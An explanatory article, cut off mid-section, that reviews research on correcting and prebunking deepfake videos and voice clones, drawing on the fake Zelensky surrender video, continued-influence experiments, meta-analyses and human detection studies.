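# Do Corrections and Prebunking Work Against Realistic Fake Audio and Video?

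## Fake recordings and what it means to correct one

A deepfake is a recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. People can try to limit the damage by telling others that a particular recording is fake (correction) or by preparing them before they encounter one (prebunking). Psychologists and communication researchers have tested both in experiments, and governments, broadcasters and online platforms have tried both on fakes already in circulation.

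A case from the war in Ukraine shows most of the remedies. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded, hackers put a minute-long video on the website of the television station Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to stand at a podium and tell his soldiers to surrender. "This war is not worth dying for," he seemed to say, in the translation that the Fijian broadcaster FBC News printed. The hackers also put a surrender message in the station's on-air news ticker, according to Connecticut Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022).

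The attempt failed the same day. Zelensky posted a denial minutes after the station reported the hack, according to the Wired account quoted in Mind Matters (2022), and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed copies. The video was also poorly made. The head did not fit the body, the body barely moved and the accent was off. Ukrainians were also expecting it. Soldiers had been passing around warnings about a fake capitulation video since 2 March, a researcher told CyberScoop in *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* (2022). In the same article, Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works with video, called the episode "the best case" for detection because the video was bad, there was advance warning, the target was famous and the decision was easy for platforms.

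All four favourable conditions were present at once, so the episode can't show how much each one mattered. Hetzner and Kahn (2022) wrote in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* that the video fooled nobody, but their evidence is the ridicule it drew online, which comes from people who have already recognised a fake. Some users of the Russian network VKontakte kept insisting that Zelensky had really recorded the message, then changed his mind and blamed hackers, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【烏俄戰爭】深偽影片首在烏俄資訊戰現身 冒充澤倫斯基要求烏軍投降* (2022).

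Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, call the fake surrender video a "near miss" and ask what would have happened if it had been well made. Without visible flaws, viewers would have had to rely on the advance warning and the denial. The warning would probably still have worked, because it did not depend on anyone spotting a crooked neck. The denial would have been weaker, because viewers would have had to judge between two equally convincing videos of the same man on other grounds, such as who posted each and what else he had been doing. That takes several sources and a working connection, which many Ukrainians and Russians lacked, as the scholar David Nemer noted in UVA Today's *Q&A*. Later fakes in the war have also made other kinds of claims. Russian units now use deepfakes to claim towns they do not hold,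 according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

Clark and Lewandowsky built their experiments around a further worry, that a viewer might accept the denial completely and still think a little differently about Zelensky's will to fight.

### Terms

The Zelensky video was a deepfake. A cheapfake is a misleading recording made without AI, by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. In 2019, for instance, a slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made her sound drunk. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a person's voice. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (von Sikorski and Hameleers, 2025) gives the example of the automated phone call that imitated President Joe Biden during the Democratic primaries.

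Correction, or debunking, means telling people that a claim or recording they have already encountered is false, usually with reasons. On Facebook, Ukraine 24 corrected a fake video of Zelensky without giving reasons ("THIS IS FAKE!"). Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) explained that the head was out of proportion and that the video had never appeared on Zelensky's own accounts.

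A specific warning is a notice that a particular recording is fake. A general warning is a notice that deepfakes exist, without any indication of whether the recording at hand is one. Clark and Lewandowsky used both. Some of their participants read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and others read only "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The two kinds affect people differently, so the claim that "warnings work" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers used.

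Prebunking, or inoculation, means teaching people about a manipulation before they encounter it, often with a weakened example. Ukraine's Center for Counteracting Disinformation did this in early March 2022, in a text that the Institute of Mass Information published. The centre asked readers to "Imagine seeing Volodymyr Zelensky on TV making a statement about surrender". It then explained that machine learning can produce such a video, that it may be almost indistinguishable from a real one, and that its aim would be to cause panic. The centre correctly guessed the content of the fake, an advantage most prebunkers lack.

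### Before, during and after

Prebunking happens before people see or hear a fake. It is difficult because the teacher rarely knows which fake is coming and the audience has time to forget the lesson. General warnings can also come early, though experimenters often show them right beside a recording.

People can get a specific warning at the moment of exposure, but only if someone has already identified the fake and the viewer notices the warning. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. They caution that real labels are often subtler and may have less effect.

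Once someone has seen a fake, only correction is possible, and it has to work against a memory the viewer already has. A claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation, which Spearing and colleagues set out, is that a retraction leaves a gap in a person's account of events. Their fake showed a witness naming a politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. Without that testimony, there is still an injured woman and a car speeding off, and the politician is the only suspect anyone has mentioned.

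These categories overlap. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their specific warning just before the video, as in prebunking, but it taught viewers nothing they could apply to other videos. Removal, which Meta, YouTube and Twitter chose in March 2022, protects only people who have not yet seen the fake.

### What studies measure

Whether a remedy works depends on what the researcher asks about afterwards. Authenticity belief is whether a person thinks the recording is genuine, which differs from whether they think its content is true. A viewer can recognise that a video of a man confessing to taking money is fake and still suspect that he took it. Survey questions can easily confuse the two. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether the video showed "what actually happened", hoping to learn whether participants suspected manipulation. Some participants based their answers on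 the noise that covered part of the soundtrack, and others on whether talking about an event counts as showing it, so the researchers set the measure aside.

Researchers also ask viewers for their opinion of the person shown, which can fall even when they don't believe the recording. Von Sikorski and Hameleers describe an experiment in which the most far-fetched deepfakes did the most to lower opinions of the politician shown, even though viewers generally did not find them credible. Another common measure is willingness to share, which reflects what people expect to do, not what they actually do.

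To measure belief in genuine recordings, researchers have to show participants real recordings as well as fake ones. They can then measure discernment, which is how well a person tells fake from real, separately from how readily that person calls any recording fake. For example, someone who calls every video fake will catch every deepfake but has no discernment.

An invented example, with made-up figures, shows how these can differ. Suppose a fake recording circulates in a town, and in it the mayor's cloned voice seems to admit that she will close the clinic. An experimenter randomly divides residents into three groups and later also plays all of them a genuine clip of the mayor.

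| Outcome | Never heard the fake | Heard it, no label | Heard it with a "this is fake" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the fake is genuine | – | 60% | 15% |
| Think she will close the clinic | 10% | 45% | 25% |
| Average rating of the mayor, 0 to 100 | 55 | 42 | 44 |
| Would share the fake | – | 20% | 8% |
| Think the genuine clip is genuine | 80% | 78% | 65% |

The label greatly reduces belief that the fake recording is real, and it cuts sharing by more than half. But a quarter of the people who received the label still expect the clinic to close, compared with a tenth of those who never heard the fake. The mayor has regained 2 of the 13 points she lost, and fewer people now accept a real recording of her as authentic.

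Few studies measure the full range of outcomes. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) list measures that run from perceived accuracy to false memories. For many of the studies, they record no delay between the deepfake and the questions, so those results cannot show whether a remedy still works a week later.

### Reading the numbers

The left-hand column of the invented table is a control group, people who go through the same study without seeing or hearing the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky criticize earlier studies of deepfake warnings for lacking one, and their own second experiment shows why it matters. Participants watched a fictional official, John Carter, confess to taking a bribe, and rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Those who saw the deepfake with no warning averaged 2.14, and those who first read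 the specific warning averaged 0.62. If the study had included only those two groups, the 1.52-point difference would have looked like a clear success for the warning.

Their control group watched a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the incriminating words, and averaged −0.29. So the fake pushed guilt ratings up by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 points with it. The warning removed a little over 60 percent of the effect. Without the control group nobody could tell whether 0.62 meant a full recovery, since people might have leaned that way about any official. (Carter was a character in a story, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that some participants may have treated the film as part of the plot.)

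Scales differ between studies, so researchers often divide the difference in means by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical participant's answer sits from the average. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, viewers who had read the specific warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The difference gives a d of 0.96, which is large by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). If answers follow a bell curve, the average warned viewer thought Carter guiltier than about 83 percent of the control group did. This d measures how much of the fake's influence remained after the warning, so a large value is bad news.

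Each figure is an estimate from a limited number of people, so it comes with a confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The d of 0.96, from 175 people, has an interval of 0.64 to 1.28. The second experiment made the same comparison with only 82 people and got a d of 0.60, with an interval of 0.14 to 1.05. Both intervals exclude zero, but the second is compatible with anything from a trivial leftover effect to a very large one.

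Deepfake viewers who read the general warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.73, compared with 0.62 for those who read the specific warning (d = 0.06). With only 40 and 34 people in the groups, the interval for d runs from −0.40 to 0.52. Either warning could be meaningfully better, so the finding of no difference is inconclusive.

Some papers instead report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers associated with one factor after setting aside the variation explained by the others. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, with 1,250 people, the warning had a much larger effect on whether participants thought the video was a deepfake (0.274) than on whether they thought the politician was guilty (0.126).

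### Three questions

A good test of whether corrections and prebunking work, and on which outcomes, needs a control group that never saw or heard the fake and, ideally, a measurement some days later.

Researchers call the form in which a claim arrives (text, still image, audio or video) its modality. A voice clone has none of the visual flaws that can reveal a fake video, such as mismatched lip movements or a badly fitted head, and a phone call has no obvious place for a label. To test whether these differences make audio more persuasive than text, or harder to correct, an experiment has to present the same words in both forms. Ching and colleagues found that many deepfake experiments included no comparison with another form of misinformation.

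Remedies that teach suspicion could add to people's doubts about genuine recordings. Twomey, Ching and colleagues, summarizing their 2023 paper *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* for The Conversation, reported that people on Twitter accused real footage of being fake during the war in Ukraine. Such doubt helps people who falsely call a genuine recording fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people the real version of Carter's confession, the general warning lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, although it made viewers no more likely to call the video a deepfake.

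## Laboratory retractions of written falsehoods

Psychologists studied failed corrections long before deepfakes existed, mostly by giving people a short text, retracting part of it and then asking them questions. Their results give a baseline for judging corrections of fake recordings. A warning that leaves some of a deepfake's influence in place may work no worse than the retraction of a written statement.

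### The warehouse fire

A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow devised the standard procedure in 1988. The psychologists Johnson and Seifert then tried versions of it on University of Michigan students, and their *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) made it widely known.

In Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), 64 undergraduates read a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back. An alarm call comes in at night, and a fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator named Lucas then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Other messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. No message connects the smoke or explosions with the paint and gas, so readers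 make that connection themselves. Lucas later reports that the closet was actually empty before the fire.

Johnson and Seifert varied when the retraction came. One group read it immediately after the message about the paint, and another read it near the end of the booklet. A control group never read about paint, because the fifth message told them the closet was empty.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, worked on something unrelated for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts in the messages, and ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any correction. A coder who didn't know which group a student belonged to counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored paint and gas.

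Students who read the retraction late gave 3.5 such answers on average, and those who read it at once gave 4.0, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Forgetting can't explain the difference. Everyone in the late group recalled the retraction, as did 90.9 percent of the immediate group, and the pattern held when Johnson and Seifert left out the few who did not. The immediate group's result also rules out the explanation that people draw conclusions from a falsehood and later fail to find and correct them all. These students learned that the closet was empty before they read about any explosions, so they most likely used the paint in their reasoning afterwards, knowing it had never been there.

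The experiment had no group that read about the paint without a retraction, so it couldn't show whether the retraction helped. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added such a group. Among 61 students, those who read no retraction averaged 3.88 answers based on paint and gas, and those who read one averaged 3.40, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A third group read that the closet was empty but that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. They averaged only 1.13 such answers, although 80 percent remembered what the shop sold.

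When Johnson and Seifert asked students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1 percent named the paint and gas, but 64.5 percent had referred to them somewhere in their answers as if they were real. A researcher who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the falsehood had almost no influence.

### Why people keep using a cause they know is wrong

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers build a mental model of the event, a connected account in which each development has a cause. Paint and gas explain the oily smoke, the explosions and the fumes. The retraction removes that cause without replacing it, and envelopes don't explain the explosions. The 2025 review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* describes the idea as a tendency to prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one.

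In the rival explanation, the paint and its retraction both stay in memory, but the paint comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, describe both accounts and note that both could be true.

The accounts lead to different predictions. If the hole that a retraction leaves in the story matters, it should work much better when it gives another cause for the event. A detail that explains nothing should also have little influence, even when people remember it well, as happened with the shop across the street. If retrieval matters, anything that makes the retraction easier to recall should help, and the benefit should shrink over the following days.

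Johnson and Seifert tested the alternative cause on 81 students. After the retraction, some of them read that firefighters had found several emptied steel drums, as well as gasoline-soaked rags near the bales of paper. The table gives the average number of answers that fitted each cause.

| What the messages contained | Answers based on paint and gas | Answers based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
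| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet throughout, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The bare retraction had almost no effect. Students who were given arson as a replacement explanation came close to the group that had never heard of the paint. They also remembered the retraction less often (75.0 percent, against 95.2 percent after the bare retraction), which doesn't fit well with an account based on retrieval alone. The groups had only about twenty people each, though, so the gap in recall is about five students. Even with the arson evidence, students still mentioned the paint as a fact 3.25 times on average, counting their written summaries, compared with 0.29 times in the group that never heard of it.

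Other experiments suggest that memory matters as well. In the 2026 eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a retraction that reminded readers of the original claim weakened the claim's influence, and readers also recalled the retraction better. This result fits both accounts, since seeing the claim and retraction side by side also makes it easier to revise the story. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect relied a little less on retracted information, but they still relied on it.

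Hey and colleagues tried to separate the accounts directly. They had 435 people read an invented report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish turned up in the water. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another retracted the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. Some participants learned how credible each source was before reading its statement and others only afterwards, but all knew by the time they judged the company.

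Credibility affected only participants who knew beforehand how credible the accuser and retractor were. For them, a credible accuser strengthened the accusation's influence and a credible retractor weakened it. Much of this effect depended on how participants understood the story, which Hey and colleagues measured with open questions during reading. If credibility worked by making one statement easier to retrieve, learning about it late should still have had an effect, so the result favours the mental-model account. But the open questions probably encouraged readers to build a fuller picture than they would have on their own, and Hey and colleagues report some effects that their preferred account couldn't explain by itself.

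### How much corrections achieve on average

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. A falsehood still had some influence after correction, but the correlation was only −.05. For groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to Cohen's d as

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

which gives a leftover of about 0.1 standard deviations. That is far smaller than the effect in the warehouse experiments, and it averages over corrections of very different quality. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections did better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the falsehood. They did worse when the falsehood had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed before the correction arrived.

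In a 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies of false claims about science, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reached the much bleaker conclusion that attempts to debunk the claims were, on average, unsuccessful. After fixing some coding errors, they put the average effect at d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

The number does not mean what it appears to mean. Write U for the average belief of people who met a falsehood and no correction, C for people who got the correction and N for people who never met the falsehood. There are two effects to measure, each divided by the standard deviation:

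correction effect = U − C

persistence effect = C − N

Chan and Albarracín reversed the sign of the persistence effects and pooled them with the correction effects. In an experiment that measures both, the average of the two is (U + N − 2C) ÷ 2. A correction that removes exactly half of the damage puts C halfway between U and N, so it scores zero. In the invented example of the mayor's cloned voice, the label removed 20 of the 35 points that the fake had added to expectations of a closure, which gives it a score of 2.5.

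Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed the null result to this pooling. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared it to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet did nothing. He reanalysed the data and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39, both clearly different from zero.

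Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, defended the pooling. Only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects, so using either one alone would have excluded many studies. They also saw signs that researchers leave unflattering results unpublished, which distorts the two effects in opposite directions, and pooling made the distortion less visible. But they also reported a separate correction effect of 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and wrote that they had never suggested corrections have no effect. Corrections of false science claims therefore do work, but much of the false belief remains. Simmons goes further and advises against citing even the separate averages, because the studies in them differ so much from one another.

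Corrections have had weaker effects on real-world falsehoods than on invented ones, which bears directly on realistic fakes. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 tests and found a correlation between correction and belief of .48 for falsehoods made up by researchers but only .14 for real-world ones (d of about 1.1 and 0.3). People may resist correction less when they have no stake in the story, as with an invented stationery warehouse. The correlation was also low for political falsehoods (.15), and political figures are obvious targets for fakes.

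The short corrections that people post online may do even less. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a brief comment debunking the post. The comments lowered belief in the false posts by 0.01 to 0.16 on a four-point scale, and adding a link to a fact-check didn't reliably help. Belief was already so low in the United Kingdom that the comments had little to correct. In Brazil and India, the small effects may be due to the comments' brevity, and platform labels are even shorter.

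### Backfire

A correction backfires if it leaves people believing the falsehood more than they would have without it. Fact-checkers used to worry about this a lot because a correction has to repeat the claim, but it rarely happens. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, average belief in the corrected posts fell in all three countries, with and without a link. The eye-movement study is also evidence against the idea that repetition is harmful, because reminding people of the false claim helped.

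Some apparent backfires are probably noise. People don't always rate the same claim the same way twice, so some ratings will rise after a correction whatever its effect. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) therefore included a control group that received no corrections in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*. They found that a claim's backfire rate was strongly associated with how consistently people rated it.

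### Before, during or after

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested whether the timing of a fact-check affects how well it works. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

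| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines a week later, against no tag |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more (first experiment), 5.7% fewer (second) |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Just after the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Reluctance to give up a belief does not explain why the early tag did not work best, because those readers never had a false belief to give up. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and the tag, and that the tag fades. A tag that arrives after a judgement works like feedback on a test, which people remember better.

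Less of the advantage of tagging after the headline comes from false headlines than the table suggests. Tags shown after the headline lowered belief in false headlines by 0.123 points and tags shown alongside it by 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. The later tag did better mainly because it raised belief in true headlines. It also appeared only seconds after the headline. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about delays suggests that a fact-check published the next day would do worse, although Brashier and colleagues think delayed feedback might do better.

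The effect of corrections also clearly faded in the 2023 experiments in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. A correction accounted for a large share of the differences in how far people relied on a falsehood when they were questioned immediately (partial eta squared 0.49), but a small share after a delay (0.07).

These results support the retrieval account, whereas the waterworks and warehouse results support the mental-model account. The difference may come from the materials. A lone headline has no plot, so a tag leaves nothing unexplained and the reader only has to remember the tag. A news report about explosions, however, describes events that the reader wants to explain.

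### What makes an AI's corrections work

Conspiracy beliefs are hard to correct, but conversations with AI models have shifted them by unusually large amounts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model summarized each belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI.

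In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate, instructing the AI to inform and not persuade, or roughly halving the length of its replies. But when Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the drop shrank to 3.8 points. The experiment could only detect differences of about six or seven points or more, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.

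The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a group that chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. That group's confidence fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 after the standard conversation. Replacing the conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons kept an estimated 79 percent of the effect. Costello and colleagues think people could do about as well as the AI if they had comparable evidence.

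The no-evidence version is the closest thing here to a plain "this is false". The AI still told people that their theory was wrong, but it then used stories and appeals to empathy, so this is not a clean test of a label. It does suggest that a denial alone changes people's beliefs much less than reasons do. People gave their second rating right after the AI's messages, before they had time to forget the reasons.

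### What the theories predict for a recording

Readers of the warehouse report learn about the paint from Investigator Lucas, who could be mistaken, but someone who watches a fake confession seems to hear it directly from the person confessing. Corrections work less well against falsehoods from credible sources, according to both Hey and colleagues and Walter and Tukachinsky, and few sources seem more credible than apparent footage of the event. A label shown after the video also gives information about the source late, and in the waterworks experiment, late information about the source had no effect.

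Labeling a clip "fake" works like telling people that the closet was empty. It removes the evidence without offering another explanation, whereas the arson evidence worked because it explained the fire. On the mental-model view, the damage depends on whether an event still needs explaining. Ukraine's army went on fighting after the false surrender video, so no event needed a cause. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, the hit-and-run still needed an explanation after the fake testimony. A fact-checker can often show how somebody made the clip, but that doesn't explain the hit-and-run.

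Retractions may affect opinions of a person differently from beliefs about an event. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether retracted accusations still affect people's impressions of someone. One possible reason is that a retracted accusation keeps its effect only if it fits what people already know about the person. If so, fakes that confirm an existing suspicion are the ones to worry about.

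If the retrieval account is right, a one-word label should work well for a few minutes and badly a week later, because a face and a voice are easier to recall than the label. If findings on headlines also apply to video, the effect should fade more when the label comes before the video, as it does in many experiments.

The two accounts predict different results when people who remember the label are tested immediately. If retrieval is the whole problem, they should judge the man in the video almost as if they had never seen it. If the gap is the problem, they should still think him somewhat guilty, as the warned viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments did.

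## Experiments comparing fake text, audio and video

Correcting a fake is easier if people can already tell it's fake, and harder if a fake face or voice makes a false claim more believable than the same words in text. Researchers have mostly tested these two possibilities in separate experiments. Detection is simpler to measure because experimenters only need to play people a mix of real and fake recordings and ask which are fake.

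### Telling fake from real

For several years, the fullest evidence came from *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), which the team kept extending until a journal published it in 2024. Across five experiments, 2,215 people read, heard or watched real and fabricated speeches by politicians, mainly Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the early fakes, a voice actor spoke invented lines and software matched the president's lips to the words.

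In the first experiment, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches were real or fake. Each speech appeared in one of seven forms, from a bare transcript to a video with sound and subtitles. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned the right answer after each judgement. They were right 57 percent of the time with transcripts, 64 percent with silent video, 81 percent with sound alone and 86 percent with video and sound. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. More than 41,000 people who came across the test online also did worst on transcripts and best on video with sound. Groh and colleagues concluded that people rely more on how a politician speaks than on what the politician says.

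That advantage shrank as the fake voices improved. When the team replaced the actors with a text-to-speech system trained on the two presidents' voices, viewers caught 72 percent of the fake videos, compared with 83 percent with the actors' voices. In a later experiment with the synthetic voices, 1,006 people scored 58 percent on transcripts, 65 percent on audio alone and 74 percent on video with sound. Audio's lead over transcripts had fallen from 24 points to 7. The better voices probably don't explain the whole drop, because these participants got no feedback and didn't know how many fakes to expect.

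People scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for fakes, so Groh and colleagues showed speeches to another 200 people without mentioning fakes and asked only what came to mind. They then marked which answers hinted at a fabrication.

| Form | Suspicion of fake speeches | Suspicion of real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

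Participants showed no suspicion of two thirds of the fake videos, and listeners were hardly more suspicious of a synthetic president than of the real one. Some participants had first watched an obvious deepfake, which worked a little like a general warning. Their suspicion rose by 7.4 points for the fakes but also by 6.3 points for the real speeches, so they were not much better at telling the two apart.

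All of these fakes came from tools that are now at least three years old. In September 2026, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues reported a test using fakes from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 (*DF26*). They collected 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking at a podium, in a studio or to a webcam. An AI model described each scene, and the generators produced fakes from the descriptions, in some cases using the first frame of the real clip as well. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged five-second clips with the sound off, 30 at a sitting.

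Participants caught 52.6 percent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 percent and 69.8 percent of the fakes from two older collections shown in the same sittings. They accepted about three quarters of the real clips from each collection.

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6 percent as barely above chance, which makes the viewers sound worse than they were. The viewers called only 24 percent of the real DF26 clips fake. Someone who couldn't tell the difference at all, but said "fake" equally often, would have caught 24 percent of the fakes and not 50. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a rough measure of discernment:

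discernment = share of fakes called fake − share of real recordings called fake

On a scale from 0 (no ability) to 100 (a perfect score), the DF26 viewers scored 28.6, compared with 50.0 and 42.6 for the older collections. So people do considerably worse against current generators, but they still have some ability.

Detection also varied widely between generators. Viewers caught 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2 percent of those that the open-source model LTX 2.3 made from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake at almost exactly the same rate, so the LTX clips looked like genuine footage to them. A forger could make a clip from a photograph of a politician in the same way. However, muting the clips removed the cue that had helped Groh's participants most, and people might do better with full recordings if the fake voice is poor.

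Software doesn't yet make up for this. Shykula and colleagues tried nine automatic detectors, and most did little better than chance on the new clips.

### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service also used to make the fake Biden phone call to New Hampshire voters. Each clone needed only two short recordings of the speaker.

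In one study, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't know that some of the clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other a clone, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80 percent of the time. Listeners weren't just saying yes to everything, since they gave that answer only 11 percent of the time for two different people with similar voices. (These are medians.)

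Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, and about a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. Barrington and colleagues point out that older tests, which had put accuracy between 70 and 80 percent, used less advanced cloning tools.

The discernment measure allows a rough comparison of all these tests.

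| Recordings | Fakes called fake | Real ones called fake | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents, video with sound, voice actor | 83% | 14% | 69 |
| Presidents, video with sound, synthetic voice | 72% | 14% | 58 |
| Older face manipulations (CelebDF++), silent | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50.0 |
| Older face manipulations (DeepSpeak v2), silent | 69.8% | 27.2% | 42.6 |
| Current video generators, silent | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 |
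| Cloned voices of strangers | 60.8% | 32.6% | 28.2 |

The participants, tasks and clips differed between rows, so small gaps are not meaningful. Still, listeners in early 2025 were about as bad at spotting cloned voices as viewers in 2026 were at spotting current fake video.

The clips in the voice tests averaged about five seconds, and people did better with longer and unscripted ones. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 percent for scripted speech and 76.7 percent for unscripted. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible advice for phone calls, but it doesn't help with clips on social media.

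Listeners also tend to label voice clones as human, a consistent bias in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Training may not fix this quickly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), a brief lesson changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but did not improve their judgements.

### Two arguments about sound and pictures

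Someone who doesn't notice a fake may still not be persuaded by it. Sound and pictures could plausibly either increase belief or reduce it.

The argument that fake audio and video persuade more than fake text relies on the realism heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people trust sound and pictures more than text because they resemble the real world more closely. If people follow it, the same words should persuade most as a fake video, less as fake audio and least as text.

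The opposing argument is that every extra channel gives people another chance to notice something wrong. A written quotation has no mistimed lip movements or odd pauses, so readers can only judge whether the politician would say such a thing, and that judgment helped Groh's participants little. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) report in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* that viewers doubted political deepfakes because of both flaws in the footage and implausible content.

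Both arguments can be right, with the quality of the fake determining which effect is larger. In an experiment with 206 people, Groh and colleagues tested fakes with an effectively perfect picture by taking real footage of the two presidents and replacing the voice with that of an actor speaking the same words. People mistook the actor for the president about 15 percent of the time when they heard only the audio, and about 25 percent of the time when they also saw the footage. The footage also made people more likely to accept the presidents' own voices, so it seems to have raised trust in any voice paired with it.

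If this carries over to synthetic video, the cues that expose a fake will matter less as generators improve, but the realism heuristic will still work. Experiments with clumsy deepfakes would then underestimate the effect of convincing ones. Implausible content will remain a cue even when the video looks real.

Believing that a recording is genuine also affects opinions less than one might expect. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed political advertisements to more than 7,500 people, either as video or as a transcript. People who saw the video were more likely to believe that the events had really happened, but the video changed attitudes and intentions only slightly more than the transcript did.

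Labeling a video as fake targets the belief that it is authentic, which is mainly what the video format adds, so a label may not remove whatever effect the message would have had as plain text. This is only an inference, because Wittenberg and colleagues did not test labels or deepfakes, but it would fit the suspicion of John Carter that remained in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

### The same false story in three forms

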